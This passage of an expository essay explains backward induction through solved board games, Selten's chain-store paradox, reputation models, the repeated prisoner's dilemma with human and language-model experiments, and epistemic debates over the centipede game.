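The checkers strategy never loses, even to an opponent who plays strangely or is much more intelligent than the program. At each of the opponent's turns, backward induction selects the reply that is best for the opponent, which under strict opposition is also the worst for the player. Any other reply leaves the player at least as well off, so the player gets at least the value calculated at the start. Apt and Simon state a more general result, which goes back to von Neumann and Morgenstern: in a strictly opposed game, any strategy that belongs to a Nash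 equilibrium guarantees its player the game's value, and no strategy can guarantee more.

The entry game in the first section had no such guarantee. By backward induction, the entrant should enter and expect 2, but it would get 0 if the incumbent fought. The most it could guarantee was 1, by staying out. Fighting would hurt both firms, so the entrant had to rely on the incumbent not to harm itself. A checkers player doesn't need to rely on the opponent this way, because the opponent's mistakes can only help the player.

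Strict opposition also removes the problem of ties. If two outcomes are equally good for the opponent, they are equally good for the player, so it doesn't matter which the opponent chooses. The opponent gains nothing from knowing the player's strategy in advance, whereas in poker and other games with hidden cards, opponents can exploit a predictable player.

Such games therefore test whether people can reason backward, without also testing their beliefs about each other. *Checkmate* reports an experiment in which many world-class chess players reasoned backward correctly in Race to 100, a counting game similar to the take-away game.

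### Missed chances against weak opponents

A guaranteed minimum may be much less than a player could get from a weak opponent. Suppose a player must move with seven counters left in the take-away game. All three moves lose against good play, so backward induction ranks them equally. But if the player takes 4, every move available to the opponent wins. If the player takes 1 or 3, only one of the opponent's three moves wins, so an opponent who moves at random will choose a losing move two times in three.

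In the same way, backward induction doesn't distinguish between a safe draw and a draw that the opponent could easily lose. A player who wants to exploit weak opponents may even have to give up a guaranteed draw. Suppose a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. If a trap wins when the opponent makes a mistake, which has probability p, and loses otherwise, its expected payoff is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, which is better than a certain draw if p is above one half. As in Rosenthal's approach to the entry game, whether to set the trap depends on an estimate of p.

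Another limitation of weakly solved games is that a strategy that only guarantees a draw may miss a win after the opponent makes a losing mistake. Full backward induction would find that win, because it finds the best choice in every position. Schaeffer and colleagues say their proof may not show how to win after a mistake, and Takizawa doesn't guarantee that his Othello program will take advantage of one.

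Takizawa's *Semi-Strongly Solved* (2024) fills this gap for smaller games with a method that finds the exact value of every position that can arise when one player always makes the best move and the other makes any legal move. Solving Othello on a 6 × 6 board this way required examining 43 billion positions, about 32 times as many as a weak solution needed. A program with such a solution exploits every mistake the opponent makes, but it still doesn't choose between equally good moves by which is more likely to cause a mistake.

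### When the end is out of reach

Most chess positions are too far from the end for a program to search every line to its conclusion. The program searches to a limited depth, estimates the values of the positions it reaches, and works backward from those estimates as if they were the true results. Kim, Fang and Sandholm (2026), in *Watermarking Game-Playing Agents in Perfect-Information Extensive-Form Games*, describe this as an approximation to backward induction. The estimates may come from a formula written by programmers or from a neural network trained on games. AlphaZero, which reached superhuman strength by playing against itself, uses a neural network and explores promising moves more deeply than others.

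Suppose a program playing the take-away game estimates that an even pile is bad for the player to move and an odd pile is good, which is correct for piles of 0 to 3. With ten counters, a program that looks only at its own next move takes 4, because that is the only way to leave an even pile. But the opponent can win from 6, so the program has turned a winning position into a losing one. If it looks three moves ahead using the same rule, it correctly prefers to take 1 or 3. A deeper search often makes up for poor estimates, but it can't guarantee the result unless it reaches the end of the game.

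If every estimate is within e of the true value, we can put a limit on how much the player might lose. Working backward from the estimates gives each available move a value that is also within e of the truth. The program may underrate the best move by e and overrate another by e, so it may choose a move up to 2e worse than the best one. Over n moves, the loss can reach 2ne. This limit is useless if the program can mistake a lost position for a won one.

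Kim and colleagues prove a similar limit for a program whose estimates they deliberately distort so that others can recognise its moves and detect cheating. In one version, they raise the estimates for half the available moves by a fixed amount and lower the rest by the same amount. If the original estimates were exact, the program loses less than twice that amount per move. In their tests, small distortions hardly affected the playing strength of chess engines.

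Accidental errors can be more harmful, because they may be large and an opponent may exploit them. The program chooses the move it rates highest, and it may rate a move highest only because it has overestimated it. An opponent who sees further ahead can steer the game toward positions where this happens. Takizawa suspected that the Othello program he used made large, systematic errors in positions that rarely arise in real games. An opponent who understood those errors could aim for such positions.

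The checkers program Chinook shows the difference between playing well and being guaranteed not to lose. In 1992 Chinook narrowly lost a world championship match to Marion Tinsley, who had lost only three games between 1950 and 1991. By 1996 it was much stronger than any human player, but only the proof in 2007 ruled out the possibility that a still stronger player could beat it.

A weaker planner with a complete solution to a strictly opposed game is therefore guaranteed at least the solved result, even against a much stronger opponent. Without a complete solution, it should be wary of positions it only estimates to be good, especially if the stronger player seems willing to enter them. It may do better to simplify the game until it can calculate the result exactly. In chess, for example, it could exchange pieces to reach a seven-piece ending that the tables show to be a draw, even if it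 estimates that a more complicated position is slightly better. The guarantee also depends on the tree containing every move the opponent can make. A chess table meets this condition because the rules are fixed, but outside board games a stronger planner may find an option the weaker one never considered.

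## The chain store and the prisoner's dilemma played a known number of times

Unlike a player with a full solution to checkers, who can ignore what the opponent is like, the entrant in the entry game from the first section has to predict whether the incumbent will fight. If the incumbent faces a series of entrants and everyone knows how many there will be, backward induction gives the same answer as before, with every entrant coming in and the incumbent never fighting. This is surprising because each entrant can see how the incumbent treated the earlier ones, so fighting a few early on seems like an obvious way to scare off the rest.

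### Twenty towns

Selten (1974), in *The Chain Store Paradox*, imagined a chain store with a branch in each of twenty towns. In each town, one local firm decides whether to compete with the store. The firms decide in turn, and each sees everything that happened in the earlier towns. The payoffs in each town are the same as in the entry game. If the firm stays out, it gets 1 and the store gets 5. If it enters, both get 2 when the store accommodates it and 0 when the store fights. The store wants the highest total over all twenty towns.

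In the last town, the store has no later entrants to deter, so it accommodates, and the local firm enters. In the nineteenth town, a fight would cost the store 2 and would not deter the twentieth firm, which will enter and be accommodated regardless. The store therefore accommodates there too, and the nineteenth firm enters. The same argument applies to the eighteenth town and every town before it. Backward induction thus carries the last-round choice back through every earlier round, which is called unravelling. The store accommodates all twenty entrants and gets 20 × 2 = 40.

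Suppose the store announces that it will fight in the first seventeen towns and accommodate in the last three. If the first seventeen firms believe this and stay out, the store gets 17 × 5 + 3 × 2 = 91. The store can come out ahead even if many firms don't believe it. If ten of the seventeen enter and the store fights all ten, it gets 10 × 0 + 7 × 5 + 3 × 2 = 41, still more than the 40 it would get by accommodating in all twenty towns.

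Selten accepted the induction argument but wrote that in the store's position he would follow the deterrence plan. He had put the problem to colleagues, and most seemed to feel the same way. Kaneko and Ishikawa (2023), in *A Resolution of the Centipede Paradox*, quote his impression that mathematically trained people recognize the argument as valid, "but they refuse to accept it as a guide to practical behavior". So the chain-store paradox is that well-informed people would not act on an argument they accept as valid, and there is no contradiction in the mathematics.

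His own explanation was psychological. He proposed that people make decisions at three levels: routine, imagination and reasoning. They use routine when they rely on what worked in similar cases, imagination when they picture how events would probably unfold, and reasoning when they work from explicit assumptions. Someone can follow the reasoning to its conclusion and still act on one of the other two levels.

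Deterrence does seem more plausible when we imagine a real case. Under Selten's assumptions, a local firm's owner in the fifth town who has just watched four price wars should be as sure of a friendly reception as the first owner was. *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1982) identifies this as the weak point. The entrants were certain the store would never fight, and after seeing it fight several times they are just as certain that it won't fight next time. A real owner would start to doubt their assumptions about the store.

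### A one-in-a-thousand chance that the store likes fighting

Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, built a model in which entrants are unsure which of two types of store they face. An ordinary store has the payoffs above, while a tough store gains from fighting and always fights. The store knows its own type. The entrants start with a small probability, p, that it is tough, and revise p as they watch how it responds to entry. The current value of p is the store's reputation. A single accommodation reduces p to zero, because a tough store never accommodates.

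It helps to rescale the payoffs. An entrant gets 0 if it stays out, b if it enters and the store accommodates, and b − 1 if it enters and the store fights, where b is between 0 and 1. An ordinary store gets a when nobody enters, 0 when it accommodates and −1 when it fights, where a is greater than 1. Selten's numbers become b = 1/2 and a = 3/2. (Subtract 1 from each of the entrant's payoffs and 2 from each of the store's, then halve them all.)

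If the store fights with probability q, the expected payoff from entering is (1 − q) × b + q × (b − 1) = b − q. The entrant should enter if q is below b and stay out if q is above b. To find q, we work backward from the last town.

With one town left, only a tough store fights. So q = p, and the entrant stays out if p is above b.

With two towns left, an ordinary store has to consider how a fight would affect its reputation. If p is above b, the store fights, because it loses 1 by fighting but gains a by preserving its reputation and keeping the last entrant out. If p is below b, the store can't have a predictable policy. If ordinary stores always fought, a fight would reveal nothing, so the last entrant would come in anyway and the store would gain nothing by fighting. If ordinary stores never fought, a fight would prove that the store was tough and keep the last entrant out, so an ordinary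 store would want to fight.

In equilibrium, an ordinary store therefore fights just often enough that the last entrant, after seeing a fight, thinks the store is tough with probability exactly b. The last entrant is then indifferent between entering and staying out, and it stays out with probability 1/a, which makes the store's expected gain from fighting equal to the cost of 1. Since a tough store always fights, Bayes' rule gives a reputation of p/q after a fight. This must equal b, so q = p/b. The entrant with two towns left stays out if q is above b, which is true when p is above b².

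One town earlier, a fight has to raise the reputation to b² to make the next entrant indifferent. Then q = p/b², and the entrant stays out if p is above b³. Each further step back multiplies the threshold by b, so with n towns left, including the current one, the entrant stays out if

p > bⁿ.

With b = 1/2, the threshold halves with every additional town.

| Towns left | Reputation needed to keep the entrant out |
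|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 2 |
| 2 | 1 in 4 |
| 5 | 1 in 32 |
| 9 | 1 in 512 |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 |
| 20 | about 1 in 1,050,000 |

Suppose entrants initially believe there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the store is tough. That is just enough to deter entry with ten towns left, but too little with nine. In Selten's game, the first eleven firms therefore stay out, although nobody has seen the store fight, and the twelfth enters. An ordinary store then fights with a probability of about one in four. If it accommodates, everyone knows it is ordinary and all the remaining firms enter. If it fights, entrants raise their estimate of the chance that it is tough to 1 in 256, which leaves the thirteenth firm indifferent between entering and staying out.

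In Selten's original units, an ordinary store can expect 5 from each of the first eleven towns. In the last nine, it can expect an average of 2 per town, the same as if it accommodated every entrant. Its expected total is 11 × 5 + 9 × 2 = 73, compared with 40 when the entrants have no doubt. In a longer game, the doubt adds more to the total, because the store's average still falls to 2 only in the last nine towns.

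The calculation still runs from the last town to the first, but the entrants no longer have perfect information, and what they infer from a fight depends on how often an ordinary store would fight. Kreps and Wilson therefore use sequential equilibrium, which requires every choice to be the best one given what the player currently believes, and those beliefs to follow from the strategies by Bayes' rule wherever the rule applies.

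Bayes' rule doesn't apply after a move that has zero probability in equilibrium, so some strange equilibria are possible. In one of them, both types of store accommodate the first of two entrants, because the second would take a fight as a sign that the store was probably ordinary. Kreps and Wilson exclude such cases by assuming that a fight never makes the store look less tough. Under that assumption, the outcome described here is essentially the only one.

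### Which doubts have this effect

Milgrom and Roberts reach a similar result by giving entrants a different doubt about the store. Their store always loses by fighting, but potential entrants think there is a small chance that it follows a fixed rule of fighting every firm that enters. If the store does fight every entrant, only a limited number of firms enter, however many towns there are. Suppose that staying out is always worth at least three quarters as much to a firm as entering unopposed, and that being fought is worth nothing. If firms initially put the probability of the fixed rule at one in a thousand, at most four enter. The limit is nine for a probability of one in a million and fourteen for one in a billion.

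The entrants may not even need to be in doubt about the store. An example from Milgrom and Roberts has two entrants and three equally likely situations, A, B and C. In A, the store always fights. In B and C, a fight costs it 0.2, and a town without entry is worth 1. The first entrant knows which situation is real, but the store can't tell B from C, and the second entrant can't tell A from B.

In situation C, both entrants know that the store loses by fighting, but the store can't rule out situation B. In B, a fight would leave the second entrant unsure whether the store always fights, and that doubt would keep it out. Fighting costs 0.2 and has an even chance of saving a town worth 1, so the store would fight, and the first entrant stays out. Everyone knows that the store is ordinary, but the unravelling fails because this isn't common knowledge.

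Even in these models, building a reputation is worthwhile only for a patient store. With Selten's payoffs, an ordinary store that valued each town's payoff at less than 40 percent of the previous town's would accommodate the first entrant. Reputation also works less well against an opponent that has one of its own. Kreps and Wilson consider a store and a single rival that meet repeatedly, each unsure whether the other is tough. Both may then keep up a costly fight, each hoping the other will give in first. Once both are wavering between fighting on and giving in, an ordinary store and an ordinary rival each gain nothing, on average, from the rest of the game.

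The more serious worry is that the result depends on which doubt the modeller chooses. A small probability that the store enjoys fighting produces deterrence, but a small probability of some other kind of store might produce something else. Kreps and Wilson suspected that a clever enough choice could produce almost any result, and saw nothing in game theory that would help anyone choose. They had criticised the probabilities that Rosenthal assigned directly to later moves as ad hoc, and admitted that their own assumptions about entrants' beliefs were ad hoc as well.

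The models show that unravelling depends on complete certainty about the store, since several different small doubts are enough to stop it. Whether real firms deter competitors this way is an empirical question that is hard to answer, because successful deterrence leaves few price wars to observe. Milgrom and Roberts conclude that courts shouldn't dismiss a charge of predatory pricing as implausible merely because the price war lost money in the market where it happened.

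### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

Selten thought his paradox helped clarify an older problem, the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. In a common version, each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Each player gets more by defecting whatever the other does, so in a single round both defect.

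If the two players play ten rounds and both know it, they will defect in the tenth whatever has happened before. Cooperating in the ninth therefore can't bring about cooperation in the tenth, so they defect in the ninth as well, and so on back to the first. Each ends up with 10, although each would have had 30 if both had cooperated throughout.

Unravelling is harder to escape in the prisoner's dilemma with a known number of rounds than in the chain-store game. In the twenty-town chain-store game, "always fight" and "always stay out" form a Nash equilibrium, although not a subgame-perfect one. In the prisoner's dilemma, every Nash equilibrium leads to defection in every round, as *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* notes. In the last round in which anyone would cooperate, a cooperating player could gain immediately by defecting instead. The other player could respond only by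 defecting in the later rounds, which was going to happen anyway.

*Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) shows that doubts about the other player can make cooperation rational. For example, a player may think their partner might be playing tit-for-tat, which means cooperating in the first round and then copying the other player's previous move.

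Even a little doubt about your partner's strategy can make it worthwhile to cooperate. Suppose your partner in a ten-round game either plays tit-for-tat or always defects. You could always defect, or you could cooperate until the partner defects or the last round comes, and defect from then on. Against tit-for-tat, the second plan earns 9 × 3 + 5 = 32, while always defecting earns 5 + 9 × 1 = 14. Against a partner who always defects, the second plan earns 1 point less than always defecting, because you cooperate in the first round. The second plan therefore has the higher expected score if the probability of tit-for-tat is above 1 in 19, or about 5 percent. With a hundred rounds, the threshold falls to 1 in 199.

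An ordinary partner can work this out too. It has a reason to imitate tit-for-tat, because cooperation ends once it reveals that it is not a tit-for-tat player. In the full model, the number of rounds in which anyone defects has an upper limit that depends on the payoffs and the initial doubt but not on the length of the game. In a long enough game, the players therefore cooperate in almost every round. They defect near the end, when too few rounds remain for a reputation to be worth keeping.

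The kind of doubt matters here as well. A player who thinks the partner might cooperate no matter what has no reason to cooperate, because defecting against such a partner earns 5 in every round.

### When nobody knows which round is last

Without a known last round, the unravelling cannot start. Suppose that after each round of the prisoner's dilemma there is another with probability w, and that both players cooperate until someone defects, then both defect for good. On average, continuing to cooperate yields 3/(1 − w), and defecting now yields 5 + w/(1 − w). Cooperation is at least as good if w is one half or more, so an expected length of only two rounds can be enough to sustain it.

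However, the theory then no longer makes a definite prediction, because defecting in every round is also still an equilibrium. Milgrom and Roberts find the same problem in a chain-store game with an endless series of entrants. If the store is patient enough, deterrence is an equilibrium even when everyone is certain that the store is ordinary. In another equilibrium, everyone enters and the store never fights, and there are infinitely many others.

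A random end doesn't prevent unravelling if everyone knows the latest possible round. Suppose each round leads to another with probability 0.9, but the game can never go past round 100. If the players reach round 100, they will both defect. So they will also defect in round 99, and the argument continues back to the start, even though they will almost certainly never reach either round.

However, a game with a fixed end may not unravel if the players are slightly unsure what others know about it. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* proves that a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds is enough to allow cooperation. As in the example with situations A, B and C, the players may all be well informed yet unable to rely on one another's information.

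In *Extending Games beyond the Finite Horizon*, Sakahara and Sato (2025) suggest that people may treat a very long game as endless. They use a version of set theory in which a person cannot distinguish a huge number from the next one up, just as nobody could tell a heap of a billion banknotes from a heap with one more. This may describe how people think about very long relationships, but it's less convincing for twenty towns or ten rounds, which anyone can count.

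### Experiments with people

Before 2018, experiments gave conflicting results on whether people cooperate less as they gain experience of the prisoner's dilemma with a known end. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2018), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, reanalysed the earlier experiments and ran a new one. Participants played thirty games, each lasting either four or eight rounds, and changed partners after each game. There was a difficult version and an easy version. In both, players got 51 points each per round for mutual cooperation and 39 for mutual defection. In the difficult version, a lone defector got 87 and a lone cooperator 5. In the easy version, those payoffs were 63 and 22.

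By backward induction, nobody should cooperate in any of these games, but the games differ in how much trust a player needs to try cooperating. Suppose a player is choosing between tit-for-tat and always defecting, and thinks their partner is choosing between the same two strategies. The table shows how likely the partner must be to play tit-for-tat before it is worth the player doing so too.

| Version | Gain if the partner plays tit-for-tat | Loss if the partner always defects | Probability needed |
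|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult, four rounds | 0 | 34 | 100% |
| Difficult, eight rounds | 48 | 34 | 41% |
| Easy, four rounds | 24 | 17 | 41% |
| Easy, eight rounds | 72 | 17 | 19% |

Embrey and colleagues found that the payoffs and the number of rounds significantly affected how much people cooperated at first, contrary to what backward induction predicts. The required probability accounted for an important part of this effect.

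Still, people moved toward the backward-induction solution with experience. In all four versions, they came to use strategies that cooperate up to a certain round, as long as the partner does, and then defect. Among pairs who established cooperation, the first defection came earlier as they played more games. People can learn to begin by cooperating while also learning to stop sooner, so the overall rate of cooperation may rise or fall. This helps explain why the earlier experiments seemed to disagree. Unravelling was slow and still incomplete after thirty games.

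Other experiments suggest that people's beliefs about their partners matter in roughly the way the reputation models assume. In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Andreoni and Miller tested the 1982 model and found that it predicted behaviour well. In *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel asked participants what they expected their partners to do. Participants were generally accurate, and they expected behaviour to develop differently when the game had a known end.

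People still cooperate in the last round about 10 to 20 percent of the time, which reputation can't explain because there are no later rounds for it to affect. Some of this may be error, but some people probably prefer to return a favour even when it lowers their own payoff. If so, players are right to allow for the possibility that their partner is one of these people, and players who are more selfish have real cooperators to imitate.

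### Language models in ten-round games

In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 language models from seven developers on 38 games. Ten of the games were cooperation games, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma. The prompts gave the payoffs, the history so far and the total number of rounds, and labelled the options with neutral letters. In games of ten rounds, three models behaved very differently.

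| Model | Cooperation in round 1 | Cooperation in round 10 | After the partner cooperated | After the partner defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 99–100% | 57% | 93% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 87% | 0% | 78% | 2.8% |
| GPT-5 Nano (OpenAI) | under 3% | under 3% | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Gemini 3 Pro's cooperation rate stayed above 54 percent through round 9 and then fell to zero. Affonso interprets this as the kind of reputation-building that Kreps and colleagues described. Affonso also suggests that Claude Opus 4.6 treats cooperation as valuable in itself, and that GPT-5 Nano defects in every round whatever its partner does.

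The figures for Claude have a simpler explanation. Affonso tested the most advanced models only against fixed strategies, such as tit-for-tat, always cooperating and always defecting. Claude nearly always copied its partner's last move, cooperating 93 percent of the time after cooperation and 4.5 percent of the time after defection. If 59 percent of its partners had cooperated in round 9, these rates would produce 0.59 × 93 + 0.41 × 4.5, or about 57 percent cooperation in round 10. The fall from nearly 100 percent may therefore reflect how many of the fixed strategies defect, rather than any adjustment by Claude for the end of the game. This explanation fits Affonso's description of Claude's cooperation as stable through the middle rounds.

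It is unclear why Claude returned cooperation in the last round, when defecting would have scored more points. Affonso notes that Claude's written reasoning mentioned fairness and mutual benefit even then, but allows that Claude may just not be inclined to apply backward induction to cooperation. It seems less likely that Claude can't apply it, because models from different developers scored similarly on games that test strategic depth. An experimenter could separate the other two explanations by asking Claude to work out the highest-scoring move in round 10 and then seeing whether it still cooperates.

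Gemini's pattern of cooperating for nine rounds and defecting in the tenth is also ambiguous. It is the best reply to tit-for-tat, as calculated above, and it could come from reputation building, a prediction of the partner's strategy or a simple rule to defect at the end. Defecting in round 10 takes only one step of backward induction. A second step would lead to defection in round 9 as well, which was uncommon in Gemini's play. Affonso still interprets the sudden drop in cooperation as a sign that Gemini has learned the logic of games with a known end.

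GPT-5 Nano's choices match the full backward-induction solution, but this is weak evidence that it reasoned backward, because a player who treated every round as a separate game would make the same choices. These choices also score poorly against many of the fixed strategies. With the payoffs used earlier, always defecting against tit-for-tat earns 14 of a possible 32 points.

Comparisons between the three models need some caution because their tests differed. GPT-5 Nano belonged to a group of mostly cheaper models that also played one another, five times per pairing, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro played each fixed strategy only once per game. All three developers have since released newer models, and earlier updates changed behaviour a great deal. Cooperation fell from 50 percent in GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 percent in GPT-5 Nano, but rose from 8 percent in Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57 percent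 in Gemini 3 Flash. Finding out how a current model behaves in the last round therefore requires testing that model.

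## The centipede game and what players must believe about each other

In the reputation models of the chain-store game, a small doubt about the store is enough to stop the unravelling. The centipede game, which Rosenthal introduced in 1981, raises a more basic problem. Even if two players begin with no doubts about each other, it isn't clear that they could keep the beliefs backward induction relies on after one of them makes a surprising move.

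Ann and Bob take turns, and whoever's turn it is can stop the game or continue. (The name comes from the game's tree, a long row of moves with a short exit hanging from each.) With the payoffs from Aumann (1998), in *On the Centipede Game*, a game of four moves looks like this:

| How the game ends | Ann gets | Bob gets |
|---|---|---|
| Ann stops at move 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Bob stops at move 2 | 1 | 4 |
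| Ann stops at move 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Bob stops at move 4 | 3 | 6 |
| Nobody stops | 6 | 5 |

At move 4, Bob gets 6 by stopping and 5 by continuing, so he stops. At move 3, Ann therefore gets 4 by stopping and 3 by continuing, so she stops. At move 2, Bob also compares 4 with 3 and stops, and at move 1, Ann compares 2 with 1 and stops. Ann ends up with 2 and Bob with 1, although every outcome from move 3 onward is better for both of them.

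The first player still stops at once if we require only Nash equilibrium, which is weaker than subgame perfection. Apt and Simon show this for every Nash equilibrium of a six-move version. As in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, if the players expected play to continue past the first move, whoever moved just before the expected stop would gain by stopping first.

Ann stops at move 1 because she expects Bob to stop at move 2, and he would stop there because he would expect her to stop at move 3. But Bob gets a turn only if Ann has continued at move 1, which a rational player is not supposed to do. Once he has seen her depart from backward induction, it is unclear why he should expect her to follow it at her next move.

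He wouldn't need to doubt her much. Suppose Bob thinks Ann will continue at move 3 with probability r. If he continues now and stops at move 4, he expects 3(1 − r) + 6r = 3 + 3r. Stopping now gives him 4, so he should continue if r is above one third. Similarly, if Ann thinks at move 1 that Bob will continue at move 2 with probability q, she expects 1 + 3q from continuing and then stopping at move 3, so she should continue if q is above one third. She should therefore make the surprising move if she can foresee that it would make Bob doubt her enough to continue.

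### Early objections

The economist Ken Binmore objected to backward induction along these lines in 1987 and returned to the subject in *Rationality and Backward Induction*. He argues that a rational player stays on the backward-induction path because of what she thinks would happen if she left it. But leaving it would be irrational, and the other players would be foolish to ignore that evidence of irrationality when they responded. A useful model of a player therefore has to allow for both rational and irrational behaviour.

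Binmore also defends a Nash equilibrium that most theorists dismiss. In a three-move centipede, Ann moves first and stops for certain, while Bob plans to continue with probability one third if he gets a turn. With the payoffs above, Ann expects 2 whether she stops or continues, so rationality doesn't require her to stop. She would continue if she thought Bob even slightly more likely to do so. Binmore therefore sees no sharp break between players who have perfect common knowledge of rationality and players who fall slightly short of it.

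Pettit and Sugden (1989), in *The Backward Induction Paradox*, made a related objection about the prisoner's dilemma with a known number of rounds. The players may start with a common belief in each other's rationality, but they aren't entitled to assume that this belief would survive whatever they did. If one player cooperates in the first round, the other has to give up some earlier belief, and may conclude that the first player is irrational, or is rational but has mistaken beliefs. A player who is thinking of cooperating therefore can't assume that the other would respond by defecting in every later round.

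*Decision-making and the backward induction argument* offers a reply with weaker assumptions. The players don't have to believe that they will be rational in later rounds, as long as they don't believe that they will be irrational. A decision to defect creates a presumption about later behaviour, which stands until something overturns it. But an unexpected act of cooperation might overturn it.

The economist Philip Reny showed that in a large class of games, rationality cannot remain common knowledge at every node. Suppose it were still common knowledge at move 2 of the centipede. Bob would then stop, and Ann would have known this when she continued, so she would knowingly have exchanged a payoff of 2 for 1. That isn't rational, which contradicts the assumption. Reny's argument leaves open whether the players can have common knowledge of rationality before anyone has moved.

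### Two theorems that seem to contradict each other

In *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality* (1995), Robert Aumann proved that if rationality is common knowledge at the start of a game of perfect information, the players reach the backward-induction outcome. Apt and Simon explain that the proof assumes no player is indifferent between outcomes in a way that could affect a choice.

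The theorem needs an exact definition of knowledge. Aumann starts with a set of states of the world, each of which specifies a complete strategy for every player. A player may be unable to tell some states apart, and knows something only if it is true in every state she can't rule out. She always knows her own strategy. She is rational if, at each of her nodes, there is no other strategy that she knows would give her more from that node onward. This requirement, which Aumann calls substantive rationality, also applies to nodes she is certain play will never reach.

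The proof works backward through the players' plans:

1. Bob is rational, so he plans to stop at move 4.
2. Ann knows this, so she knows that continuing at move 3 would give her 3 instead of 4. If she planned to continue, she would know of a better plan. She therefore plans to stop.
3. Bob knows that Ann has reasoned this way, so he plans to stop at move 2.
4. Ann knows that too, so she stops at move 1.

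The mathematics is sound. In *Common Knowledge as a Coinductive Modality*, Capretta proved the theorem in Coq, a program that checks every step of a proof. The assumption is also consistent, because it holds in a model with a single state in which both players plan to stop at every move.

In that model Ann stops at once, so Bob never sees anything surprising. This is how Aumann avoids Reny's contradiction, but Binmore thinks it gives up too much. Aumann insists that his conclusion implies nothing about what players would do if play left the backward-induction path. Binmore replies that the conclusion then can't show whether it is rational to stay on the path, because Ann can judge stopping only by comparing it with what would happen if she continued. He objects to Aumann's choice of model, not to his analysis of it. In *Interpreting Knowledge in the Backward Induction Problem* (2011), Binmore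 accepts that Aumann's claim can be justified, but only if "knowledge" has a suitably different meaning.

The philosopher Robert Stalnaker, in *Knowledge, Belief and Counterfactual Reasoning in Games* (1996), emphasised that anyone who deliberates has to consider situations they know will never occur, and he reached the opposite conclusion to Aumann's. Halpern's *Substantive Rationality and Backward Induction* describes a 1998 round table where Aumann said that common knowledge of substantive rationality implies the backward-induction solution, and Stalnaker then said that it does not. They appeared to be using the same definitions, and both had correct proofs.

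*Epistemic Game Theory* (Pacuit and Roy, 2012) presents a small game that shows how this can happen. Ann moves first and third, and Bob moves second. If Ann stops at move 1, both get 2. If Bob stops at move 2, both get 1. If Ann stops at move 3, both get 0, and if neither player stops, both get 3. Neither can gain at the other's expense, and the backward induction solution is to continue to the end.

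Suppose, however, it is common knowledge that Ann will stop at move 1, that Bob would stop at move 2, and that Ann would continue at move 3. Ann's plan makes sense, because she knows that if she continued at move 1, Bob would stop and she would get only 1. Bob's plan can also be rational, even though he knows that Ann would continue at move 3 and give them both 3. He also knows that she will stop at move 1, so if she continued instead, something he had been sure of would turn out to be false, and he might start to doubt his other predictions about her. If he then thought that she might stop at move 3, he could rationally stop at move 2 to avoid getting 0. Both players are rational in this sense, and everyone knows it, but they still end up with 2 each instead of 3.

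Halpern traced the disagreement to two readings of the phrase "if play were to reach this node". On Aumann's reading, Bob has all the same beliefs at move 2 as at the start, so he is still certain that Ann would continue at move 3. On Stalnaker's reading, the phrase refers to the closest situation in which Ann has actually continued at move 1, where Bob's beliefs may be different.

Halpern's model includes both readings, and he found a condition under which Aumann's conclusion also follows on Stalnaker's reading. The condition is that a surprise must not make a player consider possible any course of later play that he had already ruled out. Bob violates it in the example, because the surprise makes him think for the first time that Ann might stop at move 3.

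The dispute is therefore about how people should change their predictions after a surprise, which the mathematics alone doesn't settle. The right change seems to depend on what caused the surprise. If Ann pressed the wrong button at move 1, Bob has little reason to expect another slip. If she continued deliberately, he has learned something about how she thinks, which he can use to predict her next move.

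It also matters how much Bob must change his mind about Ann. Aumann's definition counts a choice as rational unless the player is certain that another would be better, so in Pacuit and Roy's game any doubt about Ann makes stopping rational for Bob. If he maximizes his expected payoff, however, he should stop only if he thinks she is more than two thirds likely to stop at move 3. He would have to go from being certain that she would continue to thinking that she would probably give up 3 points for both of them. In the centipede game, he needs only a one-third chance that she will continue at move 3 to justify continuing himself, and she would lose only one point by doing so and could gain two. A rational Bob is therefore more likely to depart from backward induction in the centipede game than in Pacuit and Roy's game, which Stalnaker's side uses as its example.

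### Getting the same answer from weaker assumptions

Backward induction requires less than common knowledge of rationality. Balkenborg and Winter (1997), in *A necessary and sufficient epistemic condition for playing backward induction*, replace it with what they call forward knowledge of rationality. The last mover is rational, the mover just before is rational and knows this, and so on back to the start. Nobody needs to know whether earlier movers are rational. In a game with two moves, for example, the first mover must be rational and know that the second mover is rational, but the second mover can believe that the first is irrational.

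Balkenborg and Winter prove that forward knowledge of rationality is the weakest condition on the players' rationality and knowledge that guarantees backward induction in every game with the same order of moves, meaning that any other such condition implies it. If the players depart from backward induction, the first mover either isn't rational or doesn't know that everyone will act rationally later.

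Their condition seems to answer the puzzle about Bob, because he can conclude that Ann was irrational at move 1 and still expect her to be rational at move 3. That is easy to accept if a different person makes each move, as in Balkenborg and Winter's model. They argue that this isn't a serious restriction, which may be true mathematically. But when Ann makes both moves, it is odd to suppose that her first has no bearing on what Bob should expect from her second.

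Two other arguments avoid the question of what Bob would think after an irrational move. Aumann's note on the centipede assumes only that it is common knowledge at the start that players will be rational at the nodes that play actually reaches. Suppose the latest move that play could reach under this assumption is move 3, so Ann must stop there. Then Bob knows at move 2 that he will get 3 if he continues and 4 if he stops, so a rational Bob would stop, and play can't reach move 3. The same reasoning rules out moves 2 and 4 as the latest, which leaves only move 1.

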